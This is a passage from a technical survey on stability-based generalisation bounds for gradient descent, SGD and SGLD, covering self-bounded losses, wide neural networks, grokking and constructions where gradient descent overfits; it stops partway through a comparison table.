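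On general non-convex losses, training may reach only a point with a small gradient. A 2023 result by Lei therefore measures stability by how much the gradient changes when one example is replaced. As *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) explains, if this change is at most ε and the gradients have bounded variance, the gradients of the training loss and the population risk differ by order ε + 1/√n. A small training gradient then implies a small population gradient, but the population risk may still be high.

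### Full-batch gradient descent near a ridge

The first-draw argument does not help with full-batch GD, which uses the changed example from the first step. Charles and Papailiopoulos constructed a one-parameter model where this matters. The model predicts (wx)² + wx from an input x and is trained with squared error. The two training sets share two kinds of example, in equal numbers, which give the training loss two local minima and a local maximum between them, near w = 0.598. Replacing one further example changes the downhill direction at that point from left to right.

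If the two runs of GD start close enough to the ridge, they end in different valleys. For every n and every constant step size up to 1, the authors find datasets and starting points for which the losses differ by at least 1/2. When SGD takes a first step of size 1, that step uses an example shared by both datasets with probability 1 − 1/n. The example's slope is steep enough to carry both runs off the ridge on the same side, so the final losses differ by only order 1/n on average.

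The starting points that make GD unstable lie in an interval whose width shrinks like 1/n, so a random start would usually avoid them. But a longer run may come close to a ridge later. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, call this "fence-sitting" and propose adding random noise at every step.

### Adding noise to the gradients

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) uses the update

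wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηgₜ + √(2η/θ) ξₜ,

where gₜ is the gradient on one or more examples, ξₜ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and the constant θ, called the inverse temperature, sets the amount of noise. A smaller θ means more noise. Mou and colleagues prove that, for Lipschitz losses and under mild conditions on their extreme values, ε is of order

(1/n)(k₀ + L√(θ × the sum of the step sizes)),

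where k₀ counts the early steps that are larger than about 1/(θL²). The bound depends on neither β nor the number of parameters.

When gₜ is the full-batch gradient and the loss lies between 0 and 1, a short argument gives the same rate without the k₀ term. The argument compares the probability distributions of the two runs instead of their positions.

1. From the same point w, the two training sets give gradients that differ by at most 2L/n. The next positions therefore have normal distributions with equal spread and centres at most 2ηL/n apart. Their Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most ηθL²/n².
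2. These divergences add up over the run, to at most ηθL²T/n².
3. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected losses differ by at most the square root of half this total, so ε ≤ (L/n)√(θηT/2).

No factor of 1 + ηβ appears, because each comparison starts both runs from the same point.

This bound is the easiest in this section to compute, because a practitioner chooses η, T and θ and can set L by clipping the gradient on each example to length L. The difficulty is the amount of noise needed to keep the bound small. With n = 10,000, L = 1, ηT = 100 and θ = 10,000, the bound is 0.07. In a network with a million parameters, this noise typically moves the parameters a distance of about 140, whereas the gradient steps can move them at most 100. Raising θ to 10⁸ reduces the noise by a factor of 100 but increases the bound to 7.

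Other bounds for noisy gradient methods use information from the training run. Mou and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces L with the actual gradient norms and, with an added penalty on large weights, counts older steps less, but it shrinks only as 1/√n. *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning* (2019) combines stability with related methods to obtain data-dependent bounds. In its experiments, these bounds distinguished training data with random labels from data with correct labels, which a bound that depends only on n, T and worst-case constants cannot do.

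The term √(ηT) also grows with training time, which in continual learning includes the time spent on later tasks. Farghly and Rebeschini (2021), in *Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings*, proved the first stability bounds that do not grow with T for SGLD on non-convex losses. Their bound contains a factor of 1/√η, so it becomes useless for very small step sizes. *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD* (2023) removes this problem. For noisy SGD, the non-convex bound in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) also stays finite as T grows. But as n increases, it tends to a positive number instead of zero, which depends on how far the loss is from convex.

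## Sharper bounds when the training loss is small

The bounds of Hardt and colleagues allow for a gradient of length L every time SGD uses the changed example. But a model that already fits an example well usually has a small gradient on it, so replacing that example hardly moves the parameters. Bounds that account for this depend on the training loss throughout the run instead of on L alone, and at best they fall as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

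### A small loss means a small gradient

Let f be non-negative and β-smooth on the whole parameter space. Then every w satisfies the self-bounding inequality

‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2β f(w).

As in the proof of co-coercivity, a gradient step of size 1/β lowers f by at least ‖∇f(w)‖²/(2β). Since f is nonnegative, f(w) must be at least this large, which proves the inequality. This argument doesn't need convexity. The constant 2β can't be made smaller, because the function (β/2)‖w‖² gives equality at every point.

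In logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, β is 1/4. If the loss on an example is 0.01, its gradient has length at most √0.005, or about 0.07, whereas the Lipschitz constant only limits the length to 1. The squared error ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)² has no finite Lipschitz constant on the whole space, but it satisfies the inequality with β = 1.

The logistic loss is also self-bounded, meaning that its slope is no larger than its value. Its slope with respect to y⟨w, x⟩ has size 1 − e^(−f), where f is the value of the loss, and this is always less than f. At a loss of 0.01, the gradient therefore has length at most 0.01. This is a stronger property than the self-bounding inequality, which only limits the gradient to a multiple of the square root of the loss. Near zero, the square root is much larger than the loss itself.

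### Training loss in place of the Lipschitz constant

Yunwen Lei and Yiming Ying built a stability analysis on the self-bounding inequality in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*. As in the momentum analysis by Lei and colleagues, the losses are non-negative, convex and β-smooth but need not be Lipschitz, and the measure of stability is the average squared distance

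ᾱ² = (1/n) Σᵢ E‖A(S) − A(S⁽ⁱ⁾)‖².

To bound ᾱ for SGD, compare two runs with the same draws, as before.

1. If SGD draws a shared example and η ≤ 2/β, the step is non-expansive.
2. If SGD draws example i, the distance grows by at most η times the sum of two gradient lengths, ‖∇f(wₜ; zᵢ)‖ and ‖∇f(w′ₜ; z′ᵢ)‖. Hardt and colleagues bounded this sum by 2L. By the self-bounding inequality, its square is at most 4β[f(wₜ; zᵢ) + f(w′ₜ; z′ᵢ)].
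3. These two losses have the same expectation, because exchanging the names of zᵢ and z′ᵢ exchanges the two runs. The average of f(wₜ; zᵢ) over i is the training loss R̂(wₜ).
4. Squaring the new distance creates a cross term, which the inequality (a + b)² ≤ (1 + n/T)a² + (1 + T/n)b² removes. SGD draws example i with probability 1/n, so the existing squared distance grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/T per step, and by less than e over the whole run.

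Adding up the contributions of all T steps gives

ᾱ² ≤ (8eβη²/n)(1 + T/n) Σₜ E R̂(wₜ).

The last factor is again the expected cumulative training loss.

It remains to turn this distance into a bound on the gap without using L. By the swapping identity, the expected gap is the average over i of E[f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ) − f(A(S); zᵢ)]. If dᵢ is the distance between the two outputs, smoothness bounds each difference by ‖∇f(A(S); zᵢ)‖dᵢ + (β/2)dᵢ². The gradient is that of the trained model on one of its own training examples, so its average square is at most 2β E R̂(A(S)). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

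E[R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))] ≤ ᾱ√(2β E R̂(A(S))) + (β/2)ᾱ².

When the training loss is near zero, the first term nearly vanishes and the gap is of order ᾱ².

### From 1/√n to 1/n

The cumulative training loss depends on how well the best model does. Let w* minimise the population risk and lie at distance D from the starting point. For η ≤ 1/(2β), expanding ‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² and applying the self-bounding inequality to the squared gradient leads to

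η Σₜ E R̂(wₜ) ≤ D² + 2ηT R(w*).

Suppose R(w*) = 0. The cumulative training loss is then at most D²/η, however long SGD runs. With η = 1/(2β) and T = n, the stability bound becomes ᾱ² ≤ 8eD²/n, and the average of the parameters over the run has an expected training loss of at most 2βD²/n. Substituting both into the gap bound gives an expected population risk of at most 23βD²/n. For linear regression with exact labels, β = D = 1 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.0023.

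If R(w*) is positive, the term 2ηT R(w*) grows with T, so the step size has to be smaller. With T of order n and the best η, Lei and Ying's theorem gives an excess risk of order √(R(w*)/n) + 1/n for fixed β and D. This is of order 1/√n when R(w*) is a fixed positive number, and of order 1/n when R(w*) is at most of order 1/n. The stability bound with L cannot give the faster rate even when R(w*) = 0, because the sum of L²ηT/n and D²/(ηT) is at least of order 1/√n for any η and T.

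The factor 1 + T/n makes the bound on ᾱ² grow in proportion to T once SGD has made more than one pass, even if the training loss is tiny. Self-bounded losses avoid this growth.

### Gradient descent on separable data

Suppose a linear classifier can label every example correctly with room to spare. Formally, every input has length at most 1, and there is a unit vector v with y⟨v, x⟩ ≥ γ for every example. The number γ > 0 is the margin. (No loss in this section is strongly convex, so γ has only this meaning here.)

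No finite w has zero logistic loss, so the argument with R(w*) = 0 does not apply directly. But the parameters rv have a loss of at most e^(−rγ) on every example. This bound equals 1/T when r = (log T)/γ, so the loss can be very small at a moderate distance from the origin.

Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, analyse this case by deleting an example instead of replacing it. Start full-batch GD at zero, and compare it with a second run whose training loss omits the term for zᵢ but still divides by n. One step on the n − 1 shared terms is non-expansive. The extra term moves the first run by (η/n)‖∇f(wₜ; zᵢ)‖, which is at most (η/n)f(wₜ; zᵢ) because the loss is self-bounded. Averaging over i turns f(wₜ; zᵢ) into the training loss, and summing over the steps gives

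average distance ≤ (η/n) Σₜ R̂(wₜ).

A replacement amounts to two deletions, and L = 1, so the expected gap is at most twice the expected value of this bound.

The optimisation argument used earlier for convex losses, with u = rv, shows that the cumulative training loss is at most (log T)²/(2ηγ²) plus a constant below 2. Therefore

expected gap ≤ (log T)²/(γ²n) + 4η/n,

training loss ≤ (log T)²/(2ηγ²T) + 1/T.

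The table gives these bounds for n = 10,000, η = 1 and γ = 0.5. The last column is the earlier stability bound 2ηL²T/n.

| Steps | Training loss | Gap | Population risk | Gap from 2ηL²T/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.096 | 0.019 | 0.12 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.051 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 200 |

Increasing training from 10,000 steps to a million raises the bound on the population risk only from 0.051 to 0.077. The margin γ has a much larger effect. With γ = 0.1, the bound on the gap after 10,000 steps is 0.85, larger than the loss of an untrained model.

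Earlier explanations of why GD does well on separable data relied on the direction of w approaching that of the separator with the largest margin, but the error in the direction falls only logarithmically in T. The guarantees from this approach are for the proportion of correct labels, whereas the stability bound covers the loss itself. Schliserman and Koren prove a bound of the same order for SGD with averaged parameters.

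They also compare losses with different tails. Suppose the loss falls like u^(−s) for large u = y⟨w, x⟩ and some fixed power s ≥ 1. GD then has to travel much further to reach a small loss, and for a fixed margin the bound on the population risk is of order

T^(−s/(s+2)) + T^(2/(s+2))/n.

This is smallest at T = n, where it is of order n^(−s/(s+2)). Training forever leads to a separator with a guaranteed error rate of order n^(−(s−1)/(s+1)). For s = 2 the two rates are n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/3), so stopping early gives the better guarantee. A tail that falls faster than exponentially does not help much either. With a tail of e^(−u²), the training loss bound improves to order (log T)/(γ²T), but the loss's slope is much larger than its value, and the gap bound stays at order (log T)²/(γ²n).

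### Wide networks and the kernel regime

To see how close a wide network comes to having a convex loss, take a two-layer network with m hidden neurons,

Φ(w, x) = (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩),

where wⱼ holds the weights of neuron j, the output signs aⱼ = ±1 stay fixed, and training changes only the vectors wⱼ. The activation function σ has first and second derivatives of size at most 1, and inputs have length at most 1. Smooth activations such as softplus, log(1 + eᵘ), meet this condition. The common ReLU activation, max{0, u}, does not, because it has a corner.

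The gradient of Φ with respect to all the weights has length at most 1 for any width m, but the second derivative shrinks as m grows. Each neuron depends only on its own weights, so the Hessian of Φ is block diagonal, with one block per neuron, and each block has norm at most 1/√m. By Taylor's theorem, the network's output therefore differs from its linear approximation at w₀ by at most ‖w − w₀‖²/(2√m). With 10,000 neurons, this bound is 0.005 after a movement of length 1 and 0.5 after a movement of length 10.

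If the weights move so little that the linear approximation stays accurate, training is in the kernel regime. The network then behaves almost like a linear model whose features for the input x are the entries of ∇Φ(w₀, x), so results for linear models carry over. The inner products of these feature vectors form the neural tangent kernel.

Richards and Kuzborskij (2021), in *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks*, bounded the gap for squared error without this linear approximation. They use the width only to limit how negative the curvature of the training loss can be. For m of order (ηT)⁵ or more, their bound on the expected gap is of order

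(ηT/n)(1 + ηT/n) × E min over w of [R̂(w) + c‖w − w₀‖²/(ηT)]

for a constant c. If some network at distance D from w₀ fits the training data exactly, the minimum is at most cD²/(ηT), and for ηT ≤ n the gap is of order D²/n. The shortest path from the starting point to a perfect fit therefore controls the bound. The minimum runs over all weights, including those that the kernel approximation would suggest, so the result also recovers earlier bounds for the kernel regime.

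Richards and Kuzborskij show that early stopping still works when the labels are noisy. If η is constant, T grows like n^a for some a between 0 and 1, and a network within a bounded distance of w₀ attains the lowest possible risk, then the risk of GD tends to that value.

The required width is the main problem. Ignoring constants, (ηT)⁵ is 10¹⁰ neurons at ηT = 100. The proof doesn't use the kernel approximation, but the approximation is already accurate at that width. GD can move the weights at most √(2ηT R̂(w₀)) in total, so the approximation error is about a thousandth of the initial loss.

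The PL condition from the previous section also holds for very wide networks with squared error. Richards and Kuzborskij point out that the resulting bound on the generalisation gap is of little use here. It is proportional to β/(νn), and for typical random inputs with d coordinates, β/ν grows like n/d, so more data do not reduce the bound.

### How much a step on a network of width m expands distances

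In *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width*, Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2023) reduced the required width by using a self-bounded loss. The loss is f(w; z) = φ(yΦ(w, x)), where φ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)) is the logistic loss, and a full-batch gradient step is G(w) = w − η∇R̂(w) with η ≤ 4.

1. The difference G(w) − G(w′) is the average of (I − η∇²R̂(v))(w − w′) over the points v on the segment between w and w′. The step therefore expands the distance by at most the largest value of |1 − ηλ|, where λ is any eigenvalue of ∇²R̂(v) on that segment.
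2. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the loss on one example is φ″ ∇Φ∇Φᵀ + yφ′ ∇²Φ. The first part has no negative eigenvalues and is at most 1/4 in size. The second part can have negative eigenvalues, but its size is at most |φ′|/√m.
3. Let s(v) be the average of |φ′| over the training examples at v. The eigenvalues λ then lie between −s(v)/√m and 1/4 + s(v)/√m.
4. A negative λ gives 1 − ηλ ≤ 1 + ηs(v)/√m. Since η ≤ 4, a positive λ cannot give a larger value of |1 − ηλ|.

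Hence

‖G(w) − G(w′)‖ ≤ (1 + (η/√m) max s(v)) ‖w − w′‖,

where the maximum is over the segment. For any loss with slope at most 1, the factor is at most 1 + η/√m. This bound does not improve during training. With η = 1 and m = 10,000 it is 1.01 per step, or about 21,000 over 1,000 steps. An earlier stability analysis for Lipschitz losses, by Richards and Rabbat, accordingly required m to grow like T².

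The logistic loss is self-bounded, so s(v) ≤ R̂(v) and the factor is at most 1 + (η/√m) max R̂(v). As the training loss falls, the steps become almost non-expansive.

One difficulty remains. Both runs may have small loss while a point between them has a large one, since the loss is not convex. Taheri and Thrampoulidis rule this out when the runs are close enough. By step 3, no eigenvalue of ∇²R̂(v) is below −R̂(v)/√m. Let v* be the point on the segment with the highest loss. If it is not an end point, the slope along the segment is zero there, and Taylor's theorem gives

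R̂(w) ≥ R̂(v*) − (1/(2√m)) R̂(v*) ‖w − w′‖².

If √m ≥ ‖w − w′‖², the right-hand side is at least R̂(v*)/2, so the loss on the segment is at most twice the larger of the losses at its ends.

If the loss falls as 1/t in both runs, then even with this factor of 2, the expansion over 1,000 steps in the example is at most 1.17, compared with 21,000 for a loss that is only Lipschitz.

### The gap and the cumulative training loss

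The rest of the argument follows the one for separable data. Let dₜ be the distance between the run on S and the run with example i deleted. Each step multiplies dₜ by the expansion factor and adds at most (η/n)f(wₜ; zᵢ). The product of all the factors is at most the exponential of 2η/√m times the sum of the two runs' cumulative training losses. If √m is at least 6η times the cumulative loss of each run, this product is less than 2. Averaging over i and converting distance into loss as before gives

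E[R(w_T) − R̂(w_T)] ≤ (4η/n) E Σₜ R̂(wₜ),

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. This is twice the bound for the convex case. Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar apply the same lemma across a sequence of tasks.

The table shows the bound for three loss curves with η = 1 and n = 10,000, assuming that the network is wide enough.

| Training loss after t steps | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
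| 1/(t + 1) | 0.0030 | 0.0039 | 0.0058 |
| 1/√(t + 1) | 0.025 | 0.079 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.04 | 0.4 | 40 |

If the loss falls as 1/t, its sum is about log T + 0.58, so the bound on the gap is of order (log T)/n. If the loss levels off at a positive value, the bound grows linearly in T, as it did for Lipschitz losses.

The loss curve also determines how wide the network must be. Because the gradient is self-bounded, a run moves by at most η times its cumulative training loss. This bound is 9.8 for the first curve at T = 10,000. To bound the loss on the segment between the runs, Taheri and Thrampoulidis require √m to be at least 4 times the squared movement, so the network here needs about 147,000 neurons.

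Of course, nobody knows the loss curve before training. Taheri and Thrampoulidis therefore prove that the loss does fall if good weights exist near the start. Suppose that, for almost every training set, some weights at distance D from w₀ have a training loss of at most 1/T. The convex optimisation argument then needs one extra term, which accounts for negative curvature. For m ≥ 4,096D⁴, this term is a small fraction of the training loss, so the cumulative loss is still of order D²/η. For suitable step sizes, they obtain

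training loss ≤ 2/T + 5D²/(2ηT) and expected gap ≤ 24D²/n.

The main example is data that the features ∇Φ(w₀, x) separate with margin γ. If the untrained network's outputs have size at most C, there are weights with small training loss at distance D = (2C + log T)/γ from w₀. Ignoring the dependence on γ and C, the generalisation gap is then of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, and the required width is of order (log T)⁴.

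The constants are still large. With γ = 0.5, C = 1 and n = T = 10,000, the gap bound is 1.2 and the required width is about a billion neurons. But the slow growth in T is an improvement. Increasing T to a million raises the required width only about fourfold, compared with a factor of 10,000 under a condition of the form m ≥ T².

### Deeper networks

Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2024), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, extended the result to networks with ℓ hidden layers of width m. If L₀ is the Lipschitz constant of the network's output at the starting weights, they prove

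E[R(w_T) − R̂(w_T)] ≤ (2.2η(L₀ + 1/4)²/n) E Σₜ R̂(wₜ).

In a deep network the Hessian depends on how far the weights have moved, so the proof must also show, step by step, that each run stays near both its starting point and the good weights. The bound contains L₀, which can grow exponentially with depth, but it does not contain m. An earlier bound for deep networks grew like √(m/n).

The width m must be at least a constant times (6D)^(6ℓ+4), which is a much more severe condition than for two layers. For two hidden layers, (6D)^(6ℓ+4) is about 3 × 10¹² when D = 1 and about 3 × 10²⁸ when D = 10. With noisy labels, a similar theorem gives an excess risk of order 1/√n after √n steps. The width must then be at least of order n^(3ℓ+3), which is 10³⁶ for two hidden layers and 10,000 examples.

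Taheri and colleagues also compared the formula with measured gaps. They trained networks with two hidden layers on two-class problems from MNIST and FashionMNIST, which contains images of clothing. The widths ranged from 250 to 600 and the training sets from 2,000 to 12,000 examples. For each run, they computed the bound (2.2/n) Σₜ R̂(wₜ), which follows from the theorem if η(L₀ + 1/4)² is at most 1. The bounds were close to the measured gaps and small enough to be informative.

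The agreement is encouraging, but it is not a guarantee for these networks. The theorem concerns an average over training sets, and each experiment used only one. The authors could not check the width condition, and the powers above suggest that networks of this size do not meet it.

All these network results cover full-batch GD with smooth activations, and they bound only the expected gap. Among newer papers, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) covers ReLU networks, and *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers smooth deep networks trained by GD and SGD.

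### Learning outside the kernel regime

Keeping the weights close to their starting point limits how well a network can learn. In the XOR problem, each input has d coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. No linear classifier on the original inputs can solve this problem. A wide network in the kernel regime can, but existing guarantees require about d² examples, because the features ∇Φ(w₀, x) hardly change during training and are not specific to the two relevant coordinates.

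Taheri and colleagues show that much larger steps can help. They train a two-layer network with the activation u²/2 and a linear loss, using mini-batch SGD with step size η = m. After about log d steps, the weights on the two relevant coordinates have grown far more than the other weights, and the network labels almost every new input correctly. In their experiments, 20 neurons and batches of 3d examples were enough to bring test error below 1%.

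The theorem requires batches of d(log d)¹⁴ examples, which is fewer than d² only if d exceeds about 10²⁴. The theorem therefore shows only an asymptotic advantage, and the evidence for moderate d comes from the experiments. The stability bounds for networks do not apply to this method because they require small steps and a network wide enough to limit the curvature.

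## What stability bounds do not explain

### Networks that memorise random labels

In 2017, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks still reached zero training error, but their accuracy on new images was no better than chance, so the generalisation gap in the error rate was about 90 percentage points. With the true labels, similar networks classified most new images correctly.

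A training procedure that can fit random labels cannot have a small uniform stability constant ε, even when it trains on the true labels. Suppose there are two classes and fair coin flips determine the labels. The logistic loss is convex in the network output u and equals log 2 at u = 0, so its average over the two possible labels is at least log 2 for any u. Every model therefore has a population risk of at least 0.69. If training brings the expected training loss down to 0.01, the expected gap between population risk and training loss is at least 0.68. The expected gap never exceeds ε, so ε ≥ 0.68. Uniform stability is a worst case over all datasets, so the same ε applies when the procedure trains on real photographs with their true labels and has a much smaller gap.

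The argument concerns a fixed step size and number of steps. A run too short to fit random labels can still have a small ε. But Zhang, Bengio and colleagues found that fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones, so stopping slightly earlier does not answer the objection in general.

A measure of stability that depends on the data works better. On-average stability equals the expected generalisation gap, so it is large for random labels and can be small for true ones. Cumulative training loss can distinguish the two cases. Under the earlier bound for wide two-layer networks, with n = 10,000 and η = 1, a gap of 0.68 requires a cumulative loss of at least 1,700, whereas a loss that falls as 1/(t + 1) adds up to less than 10 over 10,000 steps. The bound explains why a network that fits its data quickly has a small gap, but not why networks fit real photographs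 so much faster with their true labels than with random ones.

### Long training and grokking

Bounds proportional to the number of steps T grow throughout training. Bounds that increase with the cumulative training loss cannot shrink either, because each step adds a nonnegative term to that loss. So neither kind can explain a generalisation gap that shrinks as training continues.

In 2017, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry studied why networks trained with large batches did worse on new data. They attributed the difference to the smaller number of updates and removed it by training for longer. The weights' distance from their starting values grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Two runs from the same start cannot be further apart than the sum of the distances they have moved, so measurements like these suggest much slower separation than the worst-case bounds allow. The measurements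 do not show that the separation shrinks as n grows.

Grokking is a more extreme case, in which a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly improves. Oneto, Ridella and colleagues argue in *Reconciling Grokking with Statistical Learning Theory* that stability theory can explain this if we measure stability instead of bounding it by the number of training steps. They measure it as the average absolute change in the loss on a new example when one training example is deleted.

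Oneto and colleagues first trained a linear classifier on separable points in the plane, using gradient descent with the loss exp(−y⟨w, x⟩) and a step size of 0.02. The measured sensitivity and the test error both fell as training continued, even while the training error was flat. This is plausible because the direction of w slowly approaches the separator with the largest margin, and deleting most training points does not change that separator. However, they deliberately placed the test points close to this separator, so the test and training distributions differ, and the theorem linking stability to the generalisation gap does not apply.

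Their other experiment repeated the original demonstration of grokking, on arithmetic modulo 97. Measuring stability directly would have taken too much computation, so they instead measured the condition number of the matrix of inner products between the network's internal representations, which is the ratio of the matrix's largest to its smallest singular value. This number tracked performance on new data, but it is only a proxy for stability.

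On-average stability necessarily improves whenever grokking closes the generalisation gap, so even a perfect measurement of stability would not fully explain grokking. A full explanation also needs a reason why stability improves and why it does so at that point in training.

### Good performance with a large generalisation gap

Stability bounds explain low population risk by a low training loss and a small gap R(w) − R̂(w) between the two. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) constructs convex problems where SGD reaches low population risk with neither. After one pass with η of order 1/√n, its excess risk is of order 1/√n, which is the best possible rate. But its training loss exceeds its population risk by a constant that does not shrink as n grows, so SGD is not even on-average stable here.

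In their construction, an example z is a very long list of zeros and ones, in which ones are rare. The loss is

f(w; z) = ‖z ⊙ w‖ + φ(w; z),

where z ⊙ w keeps the coordinates of w at which z is 1 and sets the others to zero. There are so many coordinates that, at each step t, some coordinate has been 1 in every earlier example. The term φ stores a record of the earlier examples in extra coordinates of w, and its slope makes SGD move by η along one such coordinate. Since ones are rare, all later examples are very likely to have a 0 there, so no later step reverses the move.

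After one pass, about n − i displaced coordinates contribute to the loss on the i-th example, which is about η√(n − i). This loss averages about (2/3)η√n over the training set, or 0.67 when η = 1/√n. A fresh example almost certainly has zeros at all the displaced coordinates, so the population risk is close to zero.

The classical analysis explains why SGD still succeeds. By convexity,

E‖wₜ₊₁ − w*‖² ≤ E‖wₜ − w*‖² − 2η E[f(wₜ; z) − f(w*; z)] + η²L².

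During the first pass, z is independent of wₜ, so the expected value of f(wₜ; z) is the expected population risk of wₜ. Summing over n steps gives the classical bound on the average excess risk, which is LD/√n for the best η. Here D is again the distance from the start to w*. The proof does not use the final model's training loss or generalisation gap.

For convex losses, a large expected gap can only be negative, which is harmless. Koren and colleagues prove that one-pass SGD with the usual step size has an expected R(w) − R̂(w) of at most order 1/√n, so on average the training loss is never much lower than the population risk. The guarantee fails if the expected loss is convex but the losses on single examples are not. The gap can then be positive and of order η²n, which is a constant at η = 1/√n, while the excess risk remains of order 1/√n.

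### Gradient descent that provably overfits

The stability bound is too pessimistic in these examples, but in other problems the same instability does harm generalisation. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) proves this for full-batch GD on convex losses with corners. The main part of the paper's loss is essentially the masked loss used above to show that uniform convergence can fail, with x at the origin.

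1. With at least T · 2^(n+5) coordinates, many are missing from all n training masks. Moving along them raises the population risk but not the main part of the training loss.
2. A tiny linear term has slope −1/(2n) at coordinates that the mask omits and +1 at those it selects, up to a common small factor. Averaged over the training set, the slope is negative only at coordinates missing from every mask. The first step of GD therefore makes exactly these coordinates slightly positive.
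3. A further term, max{0, maxᵢ(wᵢ − εᵢ)} with tiny thresholds εᵢ, has slope 1 along one positive coordinate at a time. Each later step lowers a new missing coordinate by η.
4. After T steps, w has length about η√T. Its training loss is close to zero, but its population risk is at least about η√T/2.

The proof shows that the averaged parameters have an expected excess risk of at least (1/16) min{η√T, 1/3}. With η = 1/√T, this lower bound is 1/48, or about 0.02, for every n. The loss is 3-Lipschitz and the parameters stay in the unit ball, so the classical upper bound for one pass of SGD is 3/√n, which is below 1/48 once n exceeds about 20,700.

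Adding the optimisation error makes the lower bound of order η√T + 1/(ηT). Reaching an excess risk of order 1/√n therefore takes at least about n² steps. The stability analysis of non-smooth losses also required this many steps, so that requirement was not an artefact of the proof. Amir and colleagues show that adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² does not reduce the number of steps. With the standard step sizes 2/(λ(t + 1)), the excess risk can be of order λ + 1/(λ√T), so reaching 1/√n again takes about n² steps. The exact minimiser of the penalised loss does have low excess risk on these problems, but GD does not get close enough to it in fewer steps.

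### Fewer parameters

This construction needs about 4 × 10³³ parameters when n = T = 100. Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024), in *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, reduced the number to about 180n² when T = n. They started from a 2016 construction by Feldman. Take exponentially many unit vectors in a space whose dimension is proportional to n, with every two of them nearly perpendicular. An example is a random subset V that contains each vector with probability 1/2, and the loss is

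max{1/2, max over u in V of ⟨u, w⟩}.

There are so many vectors that one of them, u₀, is likely to be missing from all n training subsets. The training loss at w = u₀ is then 1/2. A fresh subset contains u₀ with probability 1/2, and the loss on it is 1 when it does, so the population risk is 3/4.

Feldman's loss is flat around the origin, so GD would never reach u₀. Schliserman and colleagues use T copies of the construction in separate subspaces, so one small step towards u₀ in each copy is enough. The first step of GD stores the training set in extra coordinates of w, and the gradient of an additional loss term then points towards u₀.

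They also make the loss differentiable by rounding off its corners very slightly, but its smoothness constant β still exceeds 2/η, which is too large for the stability bound for smooth convex losses to apply. Otherwise, for T = n and η = 1/(5√n), that bound would be 2ηL² = 2/(5√n), since L = 1, and GD could not overfit by a constant.

*The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) reduced the number of parameters d to the order of n. The loss again combines Feldman's function with a term that steers GD, but here the steps build a staircase. GD raises one coordinate by η, moves the increase to the neighbouring coordinate, and repeats until the coordinates have heights η, 2η, 3η and so on. A staircase over d coordinates takes on the order of d³ steps and has length of order η√(d³). T steps therefore still produce a length of order η√T, but use only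 about T^(1/3) coordinates.

For η = 1/√T and T up to order n^1.5, GD's excess risk can be of order d/n + 1/√n. Up to logarithms, this matches the worst case over all methods that minimise the training loss, so GD has no guaranteed advantage over an arbitrary minimiser. But the constant in the lower bound is tiny. When d is at least 1,032n, the lower bound is only about 0.000007, and the SGD bound of 4/√n is smaller only when n exceeds 3 × 10¹¹.

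### A second pass of SGD

A single pass of SGD avoids this kind of overfitting because each example is new when SGD uses it. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025) showed in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* that, with η of order 1/√n, the excess risk is at most of order 1/√n after the first pass but can be a constant after the second.

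Their loss again adds a steering term to a version of Feldman's function. SGD starts at a corner, where zero is a valid slope for every example. During the first pass, the parameters w barely move, but their tiny changes encode the examples. By the second pass, w encodes the whole training set, so the steering term can lead SGD towards a vector that is in none of the training subsets. About n steps of size 1/√n are enough to move w a constant distance. The result holds for any order of the examples, whether or not SGD reshuffles them between passes.

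When SGD draws examples independently, the same overfitting can appear after about n log n steps, by which time it has probably drawn every example. Koren and colleagues prove that an average of the parameters from the first n steps, with more weight on earlier ones, has an excess risk of at most 10LD/√n, where D is here the diameter of the parameter set. Their proof uses the fact that many early draws are examples SGD has not used before.

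The table compares the constructions, with constants omitted in the last column. Every construction keeps the parameters in a ball of radius 1, but Schliserman and colleagues also cover GD without this restriction.

| Source | Algorithm | L | Number of parameters | Step size | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koren and colleagues | SGD, one pass | 4 | 2 · 2^(4n log n) | any η | size of gap: min{η√n, 1/(η√n)} |
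| Amir and colleagues | GD | 3 | T · 2^(n+5) + 20η²T² | any η | excess risk: min{η√T + 1/(ηT), 1} |
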